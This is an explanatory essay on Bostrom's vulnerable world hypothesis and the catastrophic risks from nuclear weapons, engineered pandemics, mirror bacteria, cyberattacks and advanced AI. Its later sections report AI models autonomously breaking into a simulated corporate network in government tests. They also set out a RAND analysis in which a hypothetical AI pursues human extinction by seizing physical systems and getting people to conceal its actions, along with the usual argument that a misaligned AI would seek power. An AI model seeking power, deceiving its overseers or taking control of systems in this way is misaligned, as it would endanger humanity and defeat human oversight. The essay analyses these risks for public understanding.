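# Existential risk from dangerous technologies within reach, and whether preventing their misuse would require mass surveillance

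## What does it mean to say that the world is vulnerable to its own inventions?

Existential risk from technology is the risk that an invention will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Nuclear weapons made the idea familiar. For decades the discussion was mostly about governments, since only they could build such weapons. A newer worry is that advances in biology, artificial intelligence and other fields may give comparable power to small groups or to one person. Treaties and deterrence may restrain states, but it is hard to see how they would restrain an unknown individual. Some writers have therefore asked whether monitoring everybody would be the only reliable protection. Others think the danger is overstated, or expect that better defences and a few well-placed controls would be enough.

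Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but the worry is much older.

### Before the hypothesis had a name

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that the Earth was becoming too small for technical progress. Industrial societies had relieved the tensions they created from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. He thought they were now running out of room to do either, which left a world both "undersized and underorganized".

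In his essay, reprinted with annotations in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), von Neumann rejected the obvious remedy of banning the worst technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs", and that military secrecy works for perhaps five years. A ban would have to hold everywhere, he argued, and only a world that had already settled its international quarrels could have an authority strong enough to enforce it. In the closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, he declined to offer a "complete recipe" and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

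Von Neumann had wars between states in mind. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried instead about individuals. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might require only knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, but he saw that checking whether they had done so would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and would reduce privacy. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book on the theme, *Our Final Century* (2003).

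### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to un-invent anything. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom puts this down to luck, since he sees little sign that humanity has been careful in choosing what to invent.

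To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom rewrites the history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

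Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret, but other physicists are close to it. Few will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, and telling them would spread the secret. If he gets the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, thousands of displaced physicists will wonder what the secret is. Some will work it out, and scientists abroad will find it independently. The government could try to remove the materials instead, but it cannot remove metal, and fragments of glass would lie about for generations. Nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what would happen start destroying cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, some kind of order survives with informers, police raids on private homes, constant monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot for possessing the wrong objects. In the pessimistic version, factions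 fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns when another civilisation learns to make sheet glass.

Physics does not work this way, and the story is not evidence that any such technology exists. The story matters because in 1933 nobody knew which of the two worlds they were living in, and nobody could choose between them. Michael Nielsen gives some reasons to take that ignorance seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Nielsen, a physicist by training who writes about how science works, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 if bought as electricity, so the energy in the first bombs was not what made them so expensive. He also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb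 would never go off.

A sceptic may answer that if some cheap route to ruin existed, nature would have stumbled on it during the last few billion years and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen accepts this as a reasonable argument about accidents. It is much weaker against design, because random processes have tried only a vanishing fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas somebody who understands a system can go straight to the arrangements that matter. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there and would seem impossible. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, one of them could set the surface of the planet alight. (He has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry.)

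Inventions change how dangerous other inventions are. The urn metaphor misses this because it suggests that each ball's colour is fixed before it is drawn, so a civilisation that keeps drawing must eventually draw a black one. Medical progress has made many infections less deadly than they would have been in 1900, and fire is a smaller threat to a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and a building code. How dangerous a pathogen is depends partly on the immunity of the people exposed to it. An invention can therefore make technologies not yet discovered less dangerous, but it can also increase danger, as when a new tool makes an old discovery easier to misuse.

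Bostrom partly allows for this. He suggests imagining elastic bands between some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others, and a long tubular urn, since some technologies have to come before others can be reached, an ordering often called the tech tree. The order matters because a protective invention helps most if it arrives before the thing it protects against. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The objection shows that "we are doomed" does not follow from "there is a black ball", but a dangerous ball could still come out before the ones that would have made it less dangerous.

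### The hypothesis and its threshold

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition.

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for roughly the world as it is, and he gives it three features. First, governments cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Murder, for example, still happens although it is illegal everywhere. Second, states have no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are involved. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people pursue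 money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom also defines "devastation", as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, the first threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The economic threshold is also beyond anything on record. By the estimates Bostrom cites, the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

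Such an event would be terrible, but humanity could survive it and rebuild. An existential catastrophe is worse in kind, since it means extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom notes that the hypothesis could be framed around existential catastrophe, but he deliberately chooses a lower threshold. He asks whether the results of staying in the default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and he thinks outcomes well short of extinction would be. He supposes that even people deeply suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

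Setting the bar below extinction makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, since far more technologies could kill a billion people than could kill everyone, but it also means the hypothesis can justify less. An argument that any sacrifice is worth making to avoid extinction does not apply to a disaster from which humanity would recover, particularly if the sacrifice is to live under a form of government that might last for ever.

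### Four ways for things to go wrong

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In a Type 1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would choose to cause mass destruction, makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the model case, but a technology that is harder to use can also qualify if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. The world would count as vulnerable if the same work produced a biological weapon that could kill billions from a single release, because only one group would have to succeed once.

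In a Type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do something devastating. The example is an imagined Cold War in which either side could safely strike first. In reality, by the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a surprise attack, above all missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to escape retaliation if it started a nuclear war. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack merely because it feared the other was about to.

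In Type 2b, the devastation comes from a great many people rather than from such a powerful actor. Each does something slightly harmful because they have an incentive to, and the harm adds up. Bostrom imagines a world where nobody is trying to hurt anyone, but the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so the same emissions bring 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

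Type 0 is an accident in which well-meaning people adopt a technology after ordinary scrutiny, and a hidden flaw in it then devastates civilisation. Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 the designers of an American thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo calculated a yield of six megatonnes and got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute nothing. A mistake in the atmospheric calculation could have been catastrophic. Bostrom does not think an atmospheric fire in 1945 would have been a pure case of Type 0, since fear of a German bomb might have pushed the Americans to go ahead despite a known risk. His clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic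 form of matter. Analysis puts the chance of this at practically nothing, but the analysis could be wrong, as it was for Castle Bravo.

Mass surveillance matters mainly for Type 1. A government that can see everything its citizens do is no better able to stop another government from launching missiles, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might even make wars between states worse. Emissions build up slowly, so the authorities can usually find and punish polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. In a Type 0 accident, nobody is planning harm that surveillance could uncover. With Type 1, the culprit could be anyone, punishment comes too late and does not deter people who are willing to die, and even one failure may be catastrophic. Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping an act before anyone carries it out.

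### How large is the apocalyptic residual?

The world's vulnerability depends heavily on how many people would destroy a city if they could. Nobody has counted them, but Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a world of eight billion that would be over 8,000 people, and if each had the means, civilisation would not last long. Bostrom offers no survey or dataset for the figure. He argues that human character is so varied that for almost any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction of people will choose it, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for revenge or extortion. In a very large population, even a small fraction is likely to include someone.

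There is some evidence that at least a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom judges that they would probably have used them. But two organisations are too few to estimate how many people would act if mass destruction were easy to cause, and nobody can observe that number while it is hard.

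Better mental health care or less political extremism might shrink the residual, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the Type 1 risk. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require to cause devastation, and the estimate assumes that each order of magnitude is about equally likely. Halving the residual then helps only if the required number falls between the residual's new size and its old one, a range of one doubling. There are about ten doublings between one and a thousand, and about thirteen between one and ten thousand, so halving the residual removes roughly a tenth or a thirteenth of the risk. This result depends entirely on not knowing the required number. If it became clear that a particular technology needed several thousand independent attackers, reducing their number could matter a lot.

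### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) reaches much the same fear through a thought experiment. He imagines an oracle that understands all possible technology, including everything still undiscovered. It could help people make wonderful things, but he asks whether it could also tell one person how to make, with modest means, something that threatens civilisation. He calls such knowledge a "recipe for ruin". He suspects that such recipes may exist because deep understanding tends to be dual use, serving both good and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped to produce both the transistor and the hydrogen bomb.

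Nielsen grants that societies have repaired damage caused by their inventions, and that in the past worse threats have usually drawn stronger responses. When the ozone layer thinned, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. But he doubts whether this cycle of damage, alarm and regulation can still work when one person can do the damage.

Nielsen proposes a Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough opposite to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He chose not to make it a strict negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, which is about the devastation of civilisation rather than its end. A world in which some technology was bound to kill a fifth of humanity, but could never do worse, would be both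 vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's. People who think they disagree about the vulnerable world hypothesis may therefore sometimes just have disasters of different sizes in mind.

Nielsen thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. He also thinks people's intuitions here depend on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce violent surprises, so they find destructive recipes easier to believe in than economists do. This explains some of the disagreement but doesn't show who is right. An experiment couldn't easily settle it either, because the hypothesis covers all future technologies and the circumstances in which each would appear. Inventing a cheap device capable of killing everyone would show only that catastrophe was possible, whereas the hypothesis is that it becomes extremely likely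 at some point.

Bostrom considers it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Nielsen later came to think, in *Which Future?* (2026), that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether it is vulnerable at all. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten the survival of the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, although keeping up the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he judges, bioengineering has made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at far lower cost, and he expects superintelligent AI to speed up the discovery of further dangers. Institutions as well as inventions affect how vulnerable the world is. There are so many possible technologies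 that people will never invent most of them, so laws, funding and research habits affect which ones anyone explores. Von Neumann would have been less hopeful, since he thought the parts of science were too closely intertwined for anyone to hold back some and keep the rest.

### Baseline risk

If vulnerability comes in degrees, one could try to measure it by the baseline risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe over a stated period if nobody takes new preventive measures. The period matters because the risk accumulates. If the annual risk is a constant *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An annual risk of one in a thousand therefore gives about 1 per cent over a decade, 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. In practice the annual risk would change. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when somebody finds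 an easy method of destruction and closing when protection becomes affordable.

The figure depends just as much on the policies one assumes. "No new measures" normally means that existing ones continue, such as the controls on plutonium and enriched uranium. An estimate that assumed those controls had lapsed would be higher, and it would answer a different question. The baseline is used for comparison, and the benefit of a proposed measure is the amount by which it lowers the risk from that level. The baseline is not a forecast, because it assumes no new response, and governments would almost certainly respond to the loss of a city.

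The vulnerable world hypothesis sets no date, so it could be true because of a technology three centuries away even if the baseline risk for the next twenty years were tiny. It could also be false while the danger was intolerable, since a one-in-five chance of devastation this century is not "extremely likely" but would still justify a great deal of effort. Bostrom writes that the strength of his reason for wanting better surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. For anyone deciding what to do in the next few decades, the baseline risk over those decades seems a better guide, together with how much of it comes from individuals and how much from states.

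## Which technologies within reach could enable a catastrophe?

Whether individuals or states pose the greater risk depends on the technology. A government with a large nuclear arsenal can kill hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon, which no private group can do. A contagious disease might one day let either kill that many. Five questions help compare such dangers: how much harm one use could do, who could use the technology, what holds those people back now, whether a defence exists, and how soon the danger could arise. A technology that looks alarming on one question often looks less so on another. Mirror bacteria might be worse than any existing weapon, but nobody can make them yet, while criminals already break into computer networks every day without bringing down civilisation.

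### Killing most people and killing everyone

It would be very hard to kill all eight billion people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave about 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes this point in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article about a study he proposed on whether AI could cause human extinction, which RAND published in 2025.

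Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They supposed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They counted the attempt as a failure if anyone survived, even if civilisation had collapsed.

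The RAND team concluded that nuclear war would probably fail to wipe out humanity. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Disease was a plausible route, and the team thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach those too. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, and a few hundred megatonnes of them could leave the Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, but making it would take a large chemical industry, which would have to escape international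 monitoring. The team counted this as a possible counterexample to its hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The positive findings seem more informative than the negative one, because one workable route is enough to refute the hypothesis, while finding no route through nuclear war is little evidence about technologies the team did not examine. The team also assessed the three routes separately, though a real war could bring famine and epidemics. A nuclear war that did not cause extinction could still kill several times as many people as Bostrom's threshold for devastation requires.

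### Nuclear weapons

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Nielsen points out that the remaining ones could still destroy every city of more than 100,000 people. Most of the deaths in a nuclear war might come later, because soot from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled the effects on food supplies in *Nature Food* in 2022, and estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. The figure depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Some other modellers expect much less soot, but even a quarter of that death toll would count as devastation.

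Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the main reason they don't use them is fear of retaliation. No missile defence could stop a large attack. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of luck. Nielsen mentions two occasions when one man's decision may have prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. In 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false.

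A small group trying to build a nuclear weapon would be limited more by material than by knowledge. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, once said there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, Taylor's comments led at least two people to work out plausible designs. But a bomb also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever possessed nuclear weapons.

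Cheaper enrichment would weaken this barrier. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs need, and separating it takes special machinery. During the Second World War, the United States built some of the world's largest buildings to do this. Gas centrifuges later did the same work with much less space and electricity, and a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Laser enrichment, which companies are developing for reactor fuel, might make plants even smaller and harder to detect.

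All of these are still industrial projects that take specialists, money and years of work. There is no public sign of a method that would fit in a workshop, but if somebody found one, something like Bostrom's "easy nukes" would become real. Even then, one bomb would destroy one city, so wider devastation would require hundreds of separate attackers or a war set off by the first few explosions.

### Engineered pandemics

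Unlike a bomb, a contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort by the attacker. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 per cent of the world's population, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's. Someone who set out to cause as many deaths as possible might do worse than these natural epidemics, because evolution favours pathogens that spread well, whether or not they are deadly. Billions of deaths are therefore conceivable, and a pandemic is one of the few catastrophes in which extinction is a serious possibility.

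States have long been able to work on biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. But a government has reason to hesitate before using a contagious weapon, because the disease may spread to its own population. That risk would not deter people who want to die or who want everyone to die.

It is harder to tell whether a small group could do it. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack caused no known deaths. Many assessments attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and cannot get from reading. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist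 who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn some hard laboratory work, but making a pathogen is a different task, and the case doesn't show whether an amateur could learn that too. Trials that measure how much AI adds to such a person's ability are more direct evidence.

Experts also disagree about how soon people will be able to design viruses on a computer. Nielsen writes that AI is already becoming useful for designing proteins. Virus design is some way behind, he says, but has strong commercial backing because gene therapies use modified viruses. Some experts he has talked to think the whole vision is hype, while others are strongly convinced by it.

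Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, partly because people who know the details have good reason not to list them. Nielsen's essay began as a talk with a section on particular pandemic agents. The section contained only public knowledge and made his argument more concrete, but he removed it from the published version because he saw "no good reason to collect and present such details in public". He accepts that this has a drawback. Critics can call an argument about such risks vague if it leaves out the details, and irresponsible if it includes them.

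Some defences exist. Vaccines against Covid-19 were in use within a year of the virus's discovery, though by then it had spread around the world. RAND has compared the requirements and costs of highly protective respirators, air cleaning, networks that can detect pathogens not specified in advance, and safe zones. One aim was to protect the workers who keep water, electricity and hospitals running, since a disease can kill many people indirectly if those services stop.

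### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all its molecules reversed. None is known to exist in nature, and nobody has built one.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning against trying to make mirror bacteria. Some of them had earlier hoped to make mirror cells. They worry that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might not notice a mirror bacterium until it was too late. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could also feed and multiply outside the laboratory,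 it might infect people, animals and plants and become a permanent part of the environment. Isolation protects people from diseases that spread from person to person, but it would help much less if the soil and crops were infected too.

The argument rests on inference because no mirror bacterium exists to study. The least certain step is probably whether one could thrive where most food has the opposite handedness, but the group thought it likely enough to take seriously. Testing this would ordinarily mean making a mirror bacterium, which the group wants to prevent.

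Mirror bacteria cannot be made yet because the science is unfinished. The group expected the first one to be at least a decade away and to need large investments, so it would come from a well-funded laboratory, perhaps with no hostile purpose. That would make it a Type 0 vulnerability, an accident that follows from a well-meant invention. But bacteria copy themselves, so once one existed, misusing it would be far easier than creating it had been. Of all the technologies here, mirror bacteria could do the most harm, but they also leave the most time for prevention.

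### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

By contrast, the ability to carry out computer attacks already exists, and it is improving very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. In April, a model had become the first to complete AISI's earlier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. The new test, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

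The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest cyber test. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

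*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the models' results.

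Active defenders can make a large difference. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which a team from the American cybersecurity agency CISA got into the systems of a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly noticed the intruders and shut them out. The government organisation received security alerts but did not act on them. A test without active defenders is therefore much more realistic for some targets than for others.

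Even a model with a perfect score on Zero Energy would be far from able to threaten civilisation. The models only had to take control of the Windows systems in the research part of one imaginary company. To devastate civilisation, an attacker would have to use control of computers to cause physical or economic damage, do so across thousands of differently built systems, and keep the damage going while engineers repaired it. Past attacks have done far less. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored it within hours, partly by working the equipment by hand. The NotPetya attack of 2017, often described as the costliest ever, did about $10 billion of damage, which is roughly a hundredth of one per cent of world output and far below Bostrom's economic threshold.

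If a cyberattack blacked out a continent for a long time, it could kill a great many people, because water, food deliveries and hospitals all depend on electricity. Repairs could be slow, since replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. Most of the world would probably still be able to help. Cyberattacks may be more dangerous as a step toward something else, such as the theft of dangerous biological data or a powerful AI model.

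Many people may soon have these abilities. In 2025, the best models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on AISI's cyber tests. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute does not assume that downloadable models will match the latest jumps as quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks the technology favours attackers for now because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

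### Autonomous weapons, climate engineering and molecular manufacturing

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Armies already use huge numbers of drones, some with partial autonomy. Such weapons could make mass killing easier because a dictator who orders a massacre needs thousands of people to carry it out, some of whom may refuse, while a swarm of drones might need only a few operators. But the harm grows only with the number of weapons. If each small drone killed one person, reaching Bostrom's threshold would take 1.2 billion successful attacks, so only a state or a very large company could come near it. Victims can also jam drones, shoot them down or stay indoors. Without other weapons, swarms seem likelier to kill thousands or millions than everyone. Their more lasting effect might be political, if they let a small group hold on to power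 without anyone's consent.

Climate engineering means deliberately altering the climate, usually to counteract global warming. The most discussed method is to spread fine particles high in the atmosphere, where they reflect sunlight. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 did this and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

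No single flight would do much, so a programme would have to run for years in full view of other countries, which could object or intervene. It might disrupt rainfall and harvests, governments might fight over it, and if it stopped suddenly after decades, the suppressed warming would arrive all at once. These dangers could harm hundreds of millions of people, but extinction looks very unlikely, except in the case of the deliberate heating that RAND examined. Bostrom also treats climate engineering as a protection, saying that runaway emissions may threaten civilisation only if climate engineering does not work.

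Molecular manufacturing is the most speculative of the three. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described it as building products with machines that position molecules one by one, and warned that machines able to copy themselves from common materials might spread out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were physically impossible because their parts would be too large and too sticky to handle single atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley was attacking. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular factories would not need to replicate on their own, so an accident should be avoidable, but that people might still use the factories to mass-produce weapons. Nobody has built such a factory. The possible harm has no clear upper limit, but there is too little evidence to say whether the technology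 is feasible, let alone when it would arrive.

### Advanced AI as a danger in itself

The technologies discussed so far do harm only if somebody misuses them or makes a mistake with them, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do harm on its own. In the usual argument, a system far more intelligent than people pursues a goal its makers did not intend, gains power because power is useful for almost any goal, and destroys humanity because people are in the way. Nielsen compares this to how humans have wiped out many species for convenience, without hating them.

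Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it couldn't do all of them. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. This is reassuring about existing systems, though Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI capable of all four, perhaps unintentionally. The Zero Energy result is relevant to the second requirement, since breaking into a network is one way to gain control of machinery, but not to the first or the last.

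Extinction also has stricter requirements than existential catastrophe. An AI, or a few people who controlled one, could take permanent command of the world, and humanity would lose most of its potential even though most people remained alive. People who argue about AI "doom" often fail to say which outcome they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. There is no scientific way to determine the odds.

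In Bostrom's typology, this is Type 0 if the developers wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks, and closer to Type 2a if they know the risk is serious but fear that a rival will develop the technology first. In either case, watching the general population would do little to prevent it.

### Unknown dangers, and AI that finds them faster

A list like this one can only contain dangers that somebody has already thought of. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, missed a danger when they wrongly dismissed one of its ingredients, a form of lithium. The yield was almost twice the upper end of their margin of error, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nielsen describes the danger as latent in nature, present all along but missed by outstanding scientists. He sees the same pattern, with slower effects, in asbestos, leaded petrol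 and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

If AI speeds up research, people will discover dangerous technologies sooner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the acceleration will be large. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, they write, but AI cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive work. This hardly affects the total while AI's share is small, but once that share rivals the human one, the total grows much faster. They expect this faster growth to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They say the dangers could include biological weapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

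To illustrate that pace, they compress the century after 1925 into a decade. In that decade, about 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People think no faster than before, and parliaments and regulators work at roughly their old speed.

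Research takes experiments as well as thinking, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI-driven progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, and faster in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. If so, AI would shorten the time to some of these dangers much more than others. A new way of attacking software can be tested on a computer within minutes, but a mirror bacterium or a uranium plant would still take laboratory or industrial work, however good the design.

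AI can also speed up protective research, but a defence usually has to reach everybody before it works, and Nielsen points out that it spreads only as fast as institutions act. He therefore worries less about an AI that turns on people than about one that helps them discover cheap ways to destroy themselves.

| Technology | Possible harm | Who could use it | What holds them back | Defence | How near | Bostrom's type |
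|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths; extinction unlikely | Nine states | Fear of retaliation | Almost none against a large attack | Now | 2a |
| Bombs made by cheap enrichment | One city per bomb; extinction very unlikely | Small groups, if a simple method existed | Lack of fissile material | Control of materials | No such method known | 1 |
| Engineered pandemic | Millions to billions of deaths; extinction conceivable | States; perhaps small groups | Skill, materials, risk to the attacker's own side | Partial: vaccines, respirators, clean air | Now for states; disputed for small groups | 1, or 2a for states |
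| Mirror bacteria | Possibly billions of deaths; extinction conceivable | Nobody yet; well-funded laboratories first | Unfinished science | None known to be adequate | At least a decade, by a 2024 estimate | 0, then 1 |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Perhaps many deaths from long blackouts; extinction very unlikely | States, criminals, users of capable AI | Active defenders, varied systems, repair | Good, where organisations use it | Now | 1 or 2a, if it could ever do enough damage |
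| Autonomous weapons | Thousands to millions of deaths; extinction unlikely | Mainly states | Cost of numbers | Jamming, interception, shelter | Partly in use | 2a |
| Climate engineering | Harm to hundreds of millions; extinction conceivable only from deliberate heating | States | Politics, visibility | Other states can intervene | Cooling possible within years | 2a or 0 |
| Molecular manufacturing | Unknown; extinction conceivable | Nobody yet | No working technology | Unknown | Unknown | 1, 2a or 0 |
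| Advanced AI beyond control | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control | Its developers | Limits of present systems, safety work | Imperfect | Disputed | 2a or 0 |
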